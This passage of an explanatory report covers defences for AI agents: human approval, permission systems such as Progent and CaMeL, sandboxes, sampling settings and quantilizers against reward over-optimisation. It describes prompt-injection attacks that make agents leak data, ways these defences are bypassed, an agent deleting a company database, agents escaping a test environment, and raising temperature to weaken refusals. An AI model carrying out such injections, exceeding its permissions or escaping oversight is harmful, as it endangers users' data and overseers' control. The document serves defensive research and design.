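This gives 90% for 20 prompts, 18% for 100 and 4.5% for 400. With 400 prompts, the reviewer will probably never read about the dangerous action, although it is no harder to recognise.

Now suppose a filter picks out 20 of the 400 actions for review, including 95% of the dangerous ones. The reviewer can read all 20, so the chance of stopping a dangerous action rises to 0.95 × 0.9, or about 86%, which is 19 times the chance when all 400 actions need approval.

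The chance of an accident also depends on how many dangerous actions an agent attempts. If it attempts five and the reviewer has a 90% chance of catching each one, the chance that at least one gets through is 41% (1 − 0.9⁵). If the reviewer's chance of catching each one is 13.6%, the testers' average, at least one almost certainly gets through.

Choosing which actions to send for approval is the difficult part. Feng and colleagues point out that an agent may not reliably know which actions are important enough to need it. They also worry that an agent with its own goals could take advantage of a bored user by gradually getting approval for riskier actions. Having a separate program or model choose what to send would reduce this danger, but the person would not see any important actions it missed.

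### Task length as a numerical alternative

Autonomy levels are only a ranking, so a deployer might prefer a numerical measure. One candidate is the time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete with a given chance of success, measured by how long the task takes a human. Anthropic reports that METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take humans nearly five hours.

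A company could use the horizon to decide how much work an agent may do between human checks. But it would want a success rate much higher than 50%. If an agent were equally likely to fail at every point in a task, its chance of completing a task of t hours with a five-hour horizon would be:

0.5^(t ÷ 5)

It would then succeed 90% of the time on tasks of about 46 minutes and 99% on tasks of about 4 minutes. Real failures don't follow this formula exactly, but a company that needs high reliability would have to set a limit far below the published horizon.

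METR's time horizon measures capability, not autonomy. METR's tests involve no human help and have no real consequences, while a Claude Code user may interrupt the agent every few minutes. The horizon also doesn't measure how long the model runs, since a model may finish five hours of human work much sooner. Anthropic still takes the gap between five-hour tasks and working stretches of about 45 minutes as a sign that models could handle more autonomy than people give them.

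That conclusion doesn't follow for tasks where mistakes have serious consequences. A model that fails half of its five-hour tasks may be useful for writing code that someone will test, but not for paying suppliers. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* says its horizons for Claude models come from software engineering tasks, so they are weak evidence about other work. A short task can also do great harm, as when the agent at PocketOS deleted a database in nine seconds.

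### Whether anyone should build fully autonomous agents

Margaret Mitchell and colleagues argued in 2025 that developers should not build fully autonomous agents, because the risk to people grows as users hand over more control to an agent. At Feng and colleagues' observer level, a user can't correct an agent's misunderstanding, and one early error can spoil every later step. The user can only shut the agent down, which helps only if someone notices the problem before the damage is done.

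Anthropic favours human supervision of AI but opposes laws that would require a person to approve every action, a position it bases on how people use Claude Code. New users let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic concludes that the experienced users had moved from approving each action to watching the work and stepping in when needed.

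The interruption figures are only modest evidence of good supervision. Experienced users may have attempted harder tasks, which need more correction, and the most common reason for interrupting was to give Claude missing information or correct it. Software is also unusually easy to supervise because code, unlike a bank transfer, can be tested before it is used.

Mitchell and colleagues' objection applies less to auto mode than to a fully autonomous agent, because people can still interrupt auto mode. Auto mode also returns to manual approval if the checking model blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. Anthropic's experiment shows that such a system can be safer than a person who approves nearly everything, but not that auto mode is better than an attentive expert or that an unsupervised agent would be safe. Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to systems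 that customers rely on.

Requiring approval only for irreversible actions would keep most of the benefit of both approaches. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of the actions agents took through its API were irreversible. At that rate, a person supervising an agent would see about eight prompts per 1,000 actions, few enough to read properly. However, the estimate relies on Claude's classification of each action, and nearly half of the actions were software engineering. The share would be much higher in a company's accounts department, where many actions are payments.

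## Tool permissions and access

People who approve an agent's actions one by one soon stop reading the requests, so it helps if the agent can't take most harmful actions. Security engineers call this least privilege, the principle that a program should have only the access its task needs. The agent at PocketOS had far more access than it needed, because the key it found worked for the company's whole account.

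### Least privilege for an agent

Suppose a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in a particular email. The list turns out to ask for a summary of the user's recent emails, sent to the user on Slack, a workplace messaging service. The example comes from Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*. An operator could narrow the agent's access in four ways:

| What the limit covers | Enough for this task | What broader access would allow |
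|---|---|---|
| Tools | Search and read email, look up the Slack account, send Slack messages | Sending email or deleting files |
| Arguments | Slack messages to the user only | Slack messages to anyone |
| Data | The 20 most recent emails | The whole mailbox |
| Network destinations | The email and Slack services | Uploads to an attacker's website |

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing what it is allowed to do there.

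### How software checks a tool call

A model can only propose a tool call, by writing the name of a tool and its arguments. Other software carries out the call, so an operator can put a check in between. In the example, one of the recent emails contains a prompt injection that tells the agent to forward the inbox to an outsider. If the model obeys and proposes that email, Progent, the system that Shi and colleagues built, handles the proposal in four steps:

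1. It intercepts the call before the email service receives it.
2. It collects the rules for the email-sending tool and puts rules that forbid calls ahead of rules that allow them.
3. It compares the call's arguments with each rule's conditions. The first rule whose conditions hold decides the outcome.
4. No rule allows the agent to send email, so Progent blocks the call by default. It returns an error that tells the agent to finish the task another way.

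The agent then proposes sending the user a Slack message. A rule allows messages to that recipient, so Progent lets the call through. The check doesn't use a language model, so an attacker can't change its result with persuasive text.

AgentWall, a tool for agents that run on a developer's own computer, can also ask the user for approval. In *AgentWall*, Aravind (2026) tested the default rules on 14 tool calls and got the intended outcome for 13, with an average delay of 0.2 milliseconds. In the other case, AgentWall should have asked the user about a command to delete a temporary folder, but it blocked the command because the text began like a forbidden one. That error was harmless, but a rule that matches text could also miss a dangerous command written in an unexpected way.

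A check protects only against actions that go through it. For example, users can add one version of Progent without changing the agent's code, but that version doesn't cover tools built into the agent. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) leaves it to the deployer to make sure that every action goes through the check and to protect the checking software.

### Sandboxes

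A sandbox is an isolated environment, such as a virtual machine, that limits which files and networks a program can reach. If an agent starts a program that sends 10,000 emails, the check on tool calls applies only to the call that started the program. A sandbox with no network access blocks all the emails, and this works without identifying the program's purpose.

The agent can still do damage inside the sandbox. Aravind points out that it can run the wrong command there, and that a sandboxed browser can show it a web page containing a prompt injection. If the sandbox holds the only copy of a project, the agent can delete that copy.

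Sandboxes can also have flaws. Dehghantanha and Homayoun treat the model as an "untrusted code generator" and list the sandbox among the components whose failure would undermine the whole system. OpenAI's agents escaped from a locked test environment before they broke into other companies in 2026.

### Why permissions can't be reduced to one number

Permissions form a set and not a scale, but an operator can still compare some sets. Let A(P) be the set of all tool calls that a policy P allows. A policy Q is at least as strict as P if every call that Q allows is also one that P allows:

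A(Q) ⊆ A(P)

Usually, each of two policies allows something that the other doesn't, so this test can't rank them. An operator who can grant or withhold each of n tools has 2ⁿ possible sets of permissions, and in 3ⁿ − 2ⁿ pairs one set lies inside the other. Ten tools give 1,024 sets and 523,776 pairs, of which 58,025 are nested. The operator can therefore rank only 11% of the pairs without judging which tools are more dangerous.

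Tools can be dangerous in combination, so adding up a risk score for each tool can miss the danger. If an agent can read private data, read content from strangers and send messages out, an attacker can plant an instruction in the strangers' content and have the agent send out the private data. Removing a calendar tool wouldn't stop the theft, but removing any one of these three abilities would, because the attacker would then have nothing to steal, no way to instruct the agent or no way to get the data out.

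The programmer Simon Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". It has appeared in the widely used Microsoft 365 Copilot. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes EchoLeak, a flaw in Copilot that could let a specially written email expose sensitive data without the user clicking on anything. Microsoft has since fixed the flaw.

### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the trifecta into a count. Until developers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injections, an agent should have at most two of these properties in one session:

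- it processes untrustworthy inputs
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data
- it can change things or communicate externally.

If a task needs all three, a person has to approve the agent's actions, or the developer needs another reliable way to check them. Meta uses an email assistant as an example. Each way of following the rule costs it something different:

| Property removed | How the assistant would work | What the user loses |
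|---|---|---|
| Untrustworthy inputs | It reads email only from trusted senders | Help with messages from strangers |
| Private data | It runs in a test environment without a real mailbox | Nearly everything the assistant is for |
| Changes and external messages | It sends email only to trusted recipients, or after a person approves the draft | Automatic replies to strangers |

The rule is easy to remember and apply, but the count doesn't reflect how much access each property involves. An agent that can read one customer record scores the same for private data as one that can read the whole database. An agent can also follow the rule and still cause serious damage. Meta's rule permits a coding agent to change live company systems as long as it reads only trusted material. PocketOS lost its database to a coding agent with that kind of access, with no attacker involved. Meta says the rule doesn't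 cover an agent's own mistakes or excessive privileges, and that it supplements least privilege but doesn't replace it.

The order of events also matters. Meta would let an agent browse the internet and then open internal systems, provided that it permanently loses the ability to communicate externally before opening them. The agent has all three properties over the whole session, but it can never send private data out after reading an attacker's instructions. The protection comes from breaking the path from the attacker's text to the private data and out again, and counting the properties is a convenient approximation of that.

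### Progent

A fixed list of permissions would have failed in the to-do example. When the user makes the request, nobody knows that the task will involve Slack, because that information is in the email. Progent therefore changes its rules as the task proceeds.

A language model reads the user's request and writes the initial policy, which allows only a search for that one email. When the to-do list arrives, the model proposes adding the tools for reading email and using Slack. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, the model proposes limiting Slack messages to that name.

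A separate program, called an SMT solver, checks whether each proposed change would allow any tool call that the current policy forbids. If it would not, as with the limit on Slack recipients, Progent applies the change automatically. Otherwise, as with the additional tools, the change needs approval. The injected email may cause the language model to propose permission to send email, but the solver will classify this as an expansion.

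Between approvals, the set of allowed calls can therefore only stay the same or shrink. Shi and colleagues call this property monotonic confinement, and it holds even when an attacker has fooled the language model. It holds only if the user's request is honest, the attacker can't alter the model or its basic instructions, and every call passes through Progent. It doesn't ensure that the initial policy was strict enough. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) similarly criticizes Progent's guarantees for depending on correct and complete policies, which people make mistakes in writing. Progent also can't stop attacks that use only permitted calls, such as persuading a shopping agent to choose the attacker's product, or attacks that change only what the agent writes.

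The researchers tested Progent with GPT-4o on two benchmarks. On *AgentDojo* (2024), which has 97 user tasks and 70 tools for work such as banking, travel and email, attack success fell from 39.9% to 1.0%. On ASB, it fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. On both, the agents completed about as many tasks as they did without Progent.

In these tests, Progent accepted every expansion automatically to imitate a careless user. The low attack rates therefore show that the language model wrote good policies and don't depend on the formal guarantee. The initial policy alone reduced attack success on AgentDojo to 2.5%. When a person reviewed the initial policy and every expansion, attack success fell to zero. Only 6% of the policy changes were expansions, so the reviewer had far fewer decisions to make than someone who approves every action.

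### CaMeL

CaMeL, a system from Google DeepMind, prevents its planning model from reading any text an attacker could have written. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the design with an agent that has to find Bob's email address in a group chat and send him a message about a meeting.

1. A planning model reads the user's request but not the chat. It writes a short program that reads the chat, extracts Bob's address and sends the message there.
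2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the chat and gives it to a second model, which has no tools and can only return an address.
3. The interpreter stores the address with labels that record where it came from and who may read it. The planning model never sees it.
4. Before sending the message, the interpreter applies a security rule to the call and its labels, and either allows or refuses the call.

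A prompt injection in the chat can't make the agent forward the user's files, because the planning model finished the program before the agent opened the chat. But the injection could make the second model return the attacker's address instead of Bob's. To catch this, a rule could use the labels to block messages to any address that came from an untrusted source, but it would also block the message to Bob, whose real address came from the same chat. Operators have to choose rules that prevent the theft and still let the agent complete its task.

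CaMeL's basic guarantee, control-flow integrity, is that the agent can only follow paths the planning model wrote in advance from the user's request and other trusted information, such as tool descriptions. This holds even if the second model believes everything an attacker writes. The guarantee assumes that the trusted information is trustworthy and that the interpreter works correctly. Protection against altered data, such as a false address, also depends on the security rules and on accurate labels. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) relays a criticism that the interpreter sometimes labels a value as trusted even though untrusted data indirectly determined it.

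An attacker can still influence which of the planned paths the agent takes. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) shows this with agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. If the plan includes closing any cookie notice, an attacker can disguise an advertisement as one, and the agent will click on it. Security rules are of little help because the same click could log in, delete a file or open a malicious website, depending on what is on the screen. A call to send an email, by contrast, always names a recipient.

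The guarantee also fails when agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues set up three agents, each protected by CaMeL. The first fetched job applicants' details from a database, the second coordinated the work and passed a summary to the third, and the third sent messages. An attacker had hidden an instruction in the database. CaMeL kept that text away from the planning models of the first two agents, but the coordinator included it in its request to the third. The third agent treated the request as coming from its user, so its planning model read the instruction and added a step that emailed the data to an outsider. They propose sending instructions and data between agents separately, and keeping the labels attached to the data.

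CaMeL applies its rules when the agent makes each call, so it may catch a violation late. A company might require its incident team's approval before an agent disconnects a computer from the network. If the plan has no approval step, CaMeL will block the disconnection only after the agent has done the analysis. CaMeLoT, an extension by Nikolaou and colleagues, checks every path through the plan before anything runs. If it finds a path that breaks a rule, it sends that path back to the planning model to guide the repair. It can also check requirements about a whole task, such as closing every incident ticket that the agent opens. However, it sometimes rejects a safe plan because it allows for more repetitions of a loop than would occur.

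### What the limits cost in useful work

Progent and CaMeL both did well on AgentDojo, but only 6 of its 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan after it has started. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 60 tasks that all require this. The tasks also include helpful instructions from third parties, such as an instruction on a checkout page to log in first. An agent can't complete these tasks if its defence makes it ignore all outside instructions.

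When there was no attack, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed between 52% and 60% of the tasks without a defence, between 7% and 25% with Progent, and none with CaMeL. The attack success rate with CaMeL was also zero, but this is not evidence of a useful defence when the agents complete no tasks. Progent had trouble choosing the right permissions from a larger set of tools, and its errors accumulated until it had blocked almost every tool the agent needed.

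Du and colleagues also ran both systems on the four benchmarks they used to test RATION.

| Benchmark | Attack success: no defence | Attack success: Progent | Attack success: CaMeL | Tasks completed without attack: no defence | Tasks completed without attack: Progent | Tasks completed without attack: CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 62.5% | 7.1% | 0.2% | 86.0% | 80.9% | 42.5% |
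| ASB | 46.8% | 0.7% | 19.0% | 77.8% | 81.0% | 44.8% |
| AgentDyn | 53.7% | 2.2% | 0.2% | 68.3% | 6.7% | 0.0% |
| DTap | 38.7% | 31.1% | 28.4% | 80.7% | 77.1% | 68.7% |

Du and colleagues had an incentive to show the weaknesses of rival systems, but their AgentDyn results closely match those of Li and colleagues. Permissions did worse on DTap, where most of the successful attacks still worked under both systems. Many DTap attacks probably need no forbidden call, because some only have to change the agent's answer.

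Better models may reduce the loss in performance from CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues, who include one of CaMeL's designers, tested it with five models on a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks. CaMeL reduced the share of tasks completed by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Most failures happened because the agent found information during the task that its plan didn't cover. A stronger model can write a plan that covers more possibilities. Foerster and colleagues had models write plans with about 40 branches for computer tasks, ten times as many as in CaMeL's plans for AgentDojo. Even so, the protected agents kept at most 57% of the performance that frontier models reach without protection.

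Newer models also resist many prompt injections by themselves, so permissions prevent fewer additional attacks. In a version of AgentDojo for teams of agents, Peters-Gill and colleagues ran 949 attacked tasks with each model. With no defence, attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time against the older GPT-4.1, 1.5% against Claude Fable 5 and never against GPT-5.5. CaMeL cut the rate for GPT-4.1 to 0.5%. The researchers warn that GPT-5.5 may have been immune only to the attacks in this benchmark. In a large public competition where attackers could adapt their methods, every frontier model was vulnerable to some attacks.

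### Limits that depend on the model's compliance

Unlike a limit written into an agent's instructions, a software check works without the model's compliance, as long as the agent can't get around it.

The difference matters most when an agent faces many attacks. Claude Fable 5 resisted all but 1.5% of the attacks in the test by Peters-Gill and colleagues when it had no outside defence. If it faced 100 independent attacks with that chance of success, the chance that at least one would succeed would be:

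1 − 0.985¹⁰⁰ ≈ 78%

When the same model ran under CaMeL, none of the 949 attacks succeeded.

Software limits also leave some decisions to the model, because a rule can't cover a distinction that nobody wrote down. When Du and colleagues gave an agent 12 tasks with a missing web page, it went beyond the user's authorisation in 10 of them without Progent and still did so in 7 with it. The agent needed permission to fetch web pages to do the tasks, so only a rule listing the permitted addresses would have stopped it from fetching others.

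## Sampling settings and limits on optimisation

Sampling settings change how the software picks each token while a model is writing, so they apply earlier than a permission check, which applies to an action after the model has proposed it. Temperature is a single number that an operator can turn down, but lowering it doesn't reliably make a model safer, and several providers no longer let customers change it. Limits on how hard a system searches for high-scoring outputs are more promising, and for some of them there is a mathematical bound on harm.

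### How a model draws its next token

At each step, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score. The software turns these scores into probabilities with a formula called softmax, which *SafeDecoding* (2024) describes as the starting point for every common method of picking tokens. If a token has score z and the temperature is T:

probability of the token = e^(z ÷ T) ÷ (the sum of e^(z ÷ T) over all tokens)

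A temperature above 1 shrinks the differences between scores, so unlikely tokens become more likely. A temperature below 1 does the opposite.

Suppose someone asks a model for help with a crime, and the model has only three possible first words.

| First word | Score | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorry | 4 | 93.6% | 73.6% |
| Sure | 1 | 4.7% | 16.4% |
| Well | 0 | 1.7% | 10.0% |

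At T = 1, the three exponentials are 54.6, 2.7 and 1, which add up to 58.3, so the share for "Sorry" is 54.6 ÷ 58.3, or 93.6%. At T = 2, they are 7.4, 1.6 and 1, and the share falls to 73.6%. At T = 0, the formula would divide by zero, so the software picks the token with the highest score. Even then, Google's *Adjust parameter values* warns that answers to the same prompt can vary slightly.

Two other settings discard unlikely tokens. Top-k keeps only the k most likely ones. Top-p adds up probabilities from the most likely token downwards, stops when the total reaches p, and drops the rest. With top-p at 0.8 and T = 1, "Sorry" alone reaches 0.8, so the model always begins with it. At T = 2, top-p also keeps "Sure", and after rescaling, the model begins with "Sure" 18% of the time.

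### Constrained output formats

Top-p drops tokens that are unlikely, while a constrained output format lets a developer rule out tokens because of what they would add to the answer. The developer writes a schema, which lists the fields an answer must contain and the values each field may take. As the model writes, the software gives zero probability to any token that would break the schema. OpenAI recommends schemas over its older setting, which only required the answer to be in JSON, a standard text format for data.

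If a model that handles refund requests can answer only "approve", "reject" or "escalate", a prompt injection can't make it write anything else. Each answer carries at most log₂ 3 (about 1.6) bits of information, so an attacker would need at least 31 answers to extract a 48-bit password.

The schema doesn't ensure that the model chooses correctly, so an attacker may still get the model to approve a fraudulent refund. A free-text field, such as one for the reason behind the decision, would also let the model write almost anything. The schema gives the same protection as a list of permitted tool arguments, which is only as strict as the list.

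### What temperature does to ability and refusals

Temperature seems to have little effect on problem-solving within the usual range. In *The Effect of Sampling Temperature on Problem Solving in Large Language Models*, Renze and Guven (2024) gave nine models multiple-choice problems, using five prompt wordings. Changing the temperature from 0 to 1 had no statistically significant effect on the results. Those models are now old, and randomness has less opportunity to affect a multiple-choice answer than a long task.

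Temperature also gives little control over a model's decisions. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) describes a test in which models had to produce random numbers from a given distribution, such as a bell curve. The researchers varied the temperature from 0 to 2 and tried many values of top-p and top-k, but the numbers never fitted the bell curve. Even at the best settings, a true random sample would fit that badly only about once in 14 million tries. Temperatures up to 10 didn't help either, and the models began to put their answers in the wrong place and produce absurdly large numbers. Raising the temperature makes the choice of tokens more random, but doesn't let a model choose between actions with the probabilities an operator wants. An operator who needs a random choice should have ordinary software make it.

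Refusals are more sensitive to sampling settings. In 2023, Huang and colleagues found that open models that refused harmful requests at their default settings often complied at other settings. According to *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026), high temperatures remain a particular problem. They weaken refusals by moving probability from refusing to complying, as in the three-word example. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports that refusals can also change with the random seed, the number that starts the sequence of random draws.

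Keeping the temperature low would help only when refusal is the most likely response. Suppose an attacker has worded the request so that "Sure" scores 4 and "Sorry" scores 1. The model then begins with "Sorry" 16.4% of the time at T = 2, 4.7% of the time at T = 1, and never at T = 0, where the harmful answer is certain. Harm therefore doesn't rise steadily with temperature the way it does with a vehicle's speed.

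Low temperatures can also make a problem harder for testers to find. If a model refuses 93.6% of the time, a single test will probably show a refusal, but someone who asks ten times has a 48% chance of getting at least one response that isn't a refusal. Testers need to sample many responses at every setting that users can choose.

### Which models still let users set the temperature

Customers of the main closed models have fewer of these settings than they used to. According to Anthropic's *Migration guide*, Claude Opus 5, like Claude Opus 4.7, rejects any request that sets temperature, top-p or top-k to a value other than the default. Google has deprecated the same three settings. Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite ignore them, and future Gemini models will return an error. In its *Developer's guide to Gemini 3.7 Flash*, Google tells developers who want more predictable answers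 to set the model's thinking level and give it a schema.

Users on OpenAI's developer forum report in *Request for Compatibility Matrix* that, in their own tests, the company's reasoning models generally don't accept sampling settings. GPT-5.2 is an exception, since it accepts temperature and top-p when the user turns reasoning off.

Removing these settings prevents customers from weakening refusals by raising the temperature, but it also prevents deployers from using temperature as a control parameter on these models. Whoever runs an open-weight model, however, chooses its settings. For example, Qwen3's developers recommend a temperature of 0.6, but the researchers in the random-number test were able to set it to 10.

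### Searching too hard for a high score

A system can also generate many outputs and keep the one with the best score. The score often comes from a reward model, which developers train on people's comparisons of answers to predict which answer people would prefer. That prediction is only a proxy for what people want, so a system that generates enough outputs will find some that the reward model overrates.

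This is a case of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In a well-known example, a program that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners got a high score by circling to hit the same boost repeatedly, and never finished the race.

Limiting the search could prevent such results even if nobody knows in advance which outputs score higher than they should. Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer for this purpose in 2015, while at MIRI.

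### The quantilizer and its bound

A quantilizer needs a base distribution of actions that its operators trust, such as the actions people would take in the same situation. It ranks these actions by score and draws one at random from the top fraction q. If q is 100%, it imitates people. As q approaches zero, it comes close to always choosing the highest-scoring action.

The bound on harm follows in a few lines. Let D(a) be the chance that the base distribution produces action a, and Q(a) the chance that the quantilizer chooses it. The top fraction has a total probability of q, so drawing only from that fraction multiplies the chance of each action in it by 1/q. Every other action has a chance of zero. (Only part of an action on the boundary may count.) So for every action:

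Q(a) ≤ D(a) ÷ q

Now let c(a) be the harm that action a does, which may be zero but not negative. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives:

expected harm of the quantilizer ≤ (expected harm of the base distribution) ÷ q

With q = 1%, the quantilizer does at most 100 times as much harm on average as the base distribution. Suppose once in 10,000 decisions, people take a shortcut that costs someone else $5,000. Their average harm is $0.50 per decision. In the worst case, the shortcut gets the highest score, and the quantilizer takes it once in 100 decisions, for an average harm of $50 per decision. A system that always maximised the score would take it every time and do $5,000 of harm per decision.

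This bound holds even if nobody knows which actions are harmful or how the score goes wrong. A reader of the LessWrong post *Explained simply quantilizers* asked whether a very intelligent system could get round the bound by listing thousands of slightly different versions of one dangerous action. That wouldn't work if the base distribution is fixed, because the bound depends on the total probability of the dangerous versions, not their number.

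Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, restates Taylor's proof that no other strategy offers a better guarantee than quantilization under the same assumptions. A system that combines imitation with optimisation in a weighted sum may still choose one action that people would never take, and there is no limit on how much harm that action could cause.

### Where the bound is weak

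The quantilizer can still take dangerous actions that appear in its base distribution. If people take an action that costs $1 billion once in a million decisions, a 1% quantilizer may take it once in 10,000. The bound still holds, but it allows an average harm of $100,000 per decision. At that rate, the chance of at least one such disaster over 10,000 decisions is 63% for the quantilizer, compared with 1% for people.

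Repeated choices cause a further problem when harm depends on a combination of actions. Suppose a disaster requires three unusual steps in a row, and people take each step one time in 10,000. If the steps are independent, people complete the sequence once in a trillion tries. A quantilizer that makes each choice separately could take each step one time in 100, which is 100 times as often. It would then complete the sequence once in a million tries, a million times as often as people do. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which summarises Taylor's work, acknowledges that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

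An operator could avoid this by applying the quantilizer to whole plans, so that the factor of 100 covers all three steps together. But the system would then have to find good plans among the complete plans that people would produce. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the theory to sequences of decisions and shows how to calculate the best policy efficiently, although it generalises a version for repeated games that assumes the costs of different rounds are independent.

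The guarantee also depends on the assumption that harm can't be negative. If half of people's high-scoring actions have a hidden benefit of $1 million and the other half have a hidden cost of $1 million, the average hidden effect is zero, but a quantilizer might choose only the costly half. Carey shows that if hidden effects can be arbitrarily good or bad, only pure imitation has a guarantee.

Carey tested quantilizers on three simple games in which the score differed from the real goal. In one, a pinball game, an agent could score points by trapping the ball between two bumpers. Agents trained to maximise the score exploited this difference in all three games, and the quantilizers did better than those agents at the real goal. But the quantilizers clearly beat plain imitation in only one game, in which a simulated one-legged robot had to hop forward, and only with q = 1%. In the other two,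 they did somewhat worse than imitation. Because the quantilizers learned from recorded play and only approximated the ideal quantilizer, the experiment tested one implementation rather than the theorem.

### Best-of-n selection

Best-of-n is a simpler method that draws n outputs from a model and keeps the one with the highest score. Repeated attempts can make a model more capable, but n also limits the search. An output a can be kept only if it is drawn, and the chance of that is at most n times its chance in a single draw, D(a). As before, it follows that the expected harm is at most n times the model's expected harm without selection. Best-of-100 therefore has the same guarantee as a 1% quantilizer, and n is easy to count.

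The guarantee limits only how far selection can raise the rate of harmful outputs above the model's own rate. Taylor's argument works best when the model imitates people whom the operator trusts, but developers have already trained today's commercial models to score well. If that training has made harmful outputs more common, best-of-100 may multiply the increased rate by up to 100. A customer who can see the outputs can also select again from those the provider has selected, and the two factors then multiply.

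Researchers usually measure how far selection or training has moved a model by its Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the original model. If P is the new distribution of outputs and D the original one:

KL divergence = sum over outputs of P(a) × log(P(a) ÷ D(a))

The KL divergence is zero when nothing has changed. For best-of-n, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the formula:

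KL divergence = log n − (n − 1) ÷ n

The formula for the KL divergence of best-of-n comes from ranking the original outputs from worst (0) to best (1). Best-of-n chooses an output at rank u with density n × uⁿ⁻¹, and averaging the logarithm of that density over the chosen outputs gives the formula. The logarithms are natural, so the divergence is in nats. For a quantilizer, the KL divergence is log(1/q).

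| Method | Largest possible increase in an output's probability | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Best of 10 | 10 times | 1.40 |
| Best of 100 | 100 times | 3.62 |
| 1% quantilizer | 100 times | 4.61 |
| Best of 1,000 | 1,000 times | 5.91 |
| Best of 60,000 | 60,000 times | 10.00 |

### KL penalties in training

In reinforcement learning, developers often subtract a KL penalty from the score so that the model stays close to its original version. Training then maximises:

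average score − β × KL divergence

A larger β keeps the model closer to the original. Some developers adjust β during training to hold the model's divergence from the original near a target, which makes β work much like a cap.

But a cap on KL divergence doesn't limit harm in the way that a quantilizer does, because it restricts an average over all outputs. Suppose the original model produces a certain harmful output once in a million answers. A model that produces it in 10% of answers, 100,000 times as often, and otherwise behaves as before has a KL divergence of only about 1.06 nats. Best-of-10 has a higher KL divergence, but could make the output at most ten times as common.

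### How over-optimisation was first measured

Gao and colleagues measured what happens as a system optimises harder against an imperfect reward model. Asking people to judge every output would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models on most of those labels. They then optimised language models against the smaller reward models and checked the results with the large one.

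The true score, from the large reward model, rose at first and then fell, even as the proxy score kept rising. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fitted the results:

- best-of-n: true score = d × (α − β × d)
- reinforcement learning: true score = d × (α − β × log d)

Here α reflects the early gains, and β (not the β in the penalty) reflects how quickly the reward model's errors overtake them. The best-of-n score peaks at d = α ÷ (2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that d, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak. If the score peaked at n = 20, the gain would be gone at n ≈ 9,700. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

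Reward models trained on more data were less prone to over-optimisation, while those trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same gain, so a KL limit that suits one method may not suit the other. Within reinforcement learning, a KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping early. It didn't improve the true score at any given divergence, although Gao and colleagues warned that this might depend on their training settings.

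*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same pattern in methods that train on people's preferences without a separate reward model. The formula for reinforcement learning also fitted these methods well, with GPT-4's judgements as the measure of quality.

### Why a KL limit can fail

Whether a KL limit works depends on how often the reward model makes extreme errors. An error distribution is heavy-tailed if extreme values become rarer more slowly than any exponential curve, and light-tailed otherwise, as with a bell curve. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved that with heavy-tailed errors, a model can reach an arbitrarily high average score with a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero and no real improvement.

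To see how, suppose the original model's chance of getting a score above t is 1 ÷ t², and these high scores are all errors. A new model could get such scores with probability 10 ÷ t. Its average score rises by about 10 points or more, whatever the value of t:

- With t = 1,000, it gets these scores in 1% of answers, and the KL divergence is about 0.08 nats.
- With t = 1,000,000, it gets them in one answer in 100,000, and the KL divergence is about 0.00015 nats.

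As t grows, the divergence shrinks towards zero while the gain in the average score stays the same, so a tighter KL limit would only push the model towards rarer and more extreme errors. A cap on the score itself would stop this. If no answer could score more than 100, changing 1% of the answers could add at most about 1 point to the average.

In theory, if a reward model's errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, relaxing the KL penalty lets true quality rise without limit. Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, and their scores looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for inputs with unusually high scores, but the best they found was so improbable that using it in 1% of answers would add over 13 nats of KL divergence and barely increase reward. These results are reassuring about those two models, but the independence assumption probably fails in practice,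 and future reward models may have heavier tails.

### Later findings on best-of-n

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) reviews remedies that have had mixed success, such as combining several reward models. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, worked out when a larger n is harmful. They assumed that each score is the true value plus an error, and that true values have upper and lower limits.

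| Errors in the score | True value of the chosen output as n grows |
|---|---|
| Bell curve | Keeps rising towards the maximum |
| Laplace distribution, with exponential tails | Rises to a plateau |
| Heavy-tailed | Eventually returns to the average of a random output |
| Bell curve, but widest for bad outputs | Can fall below the average |

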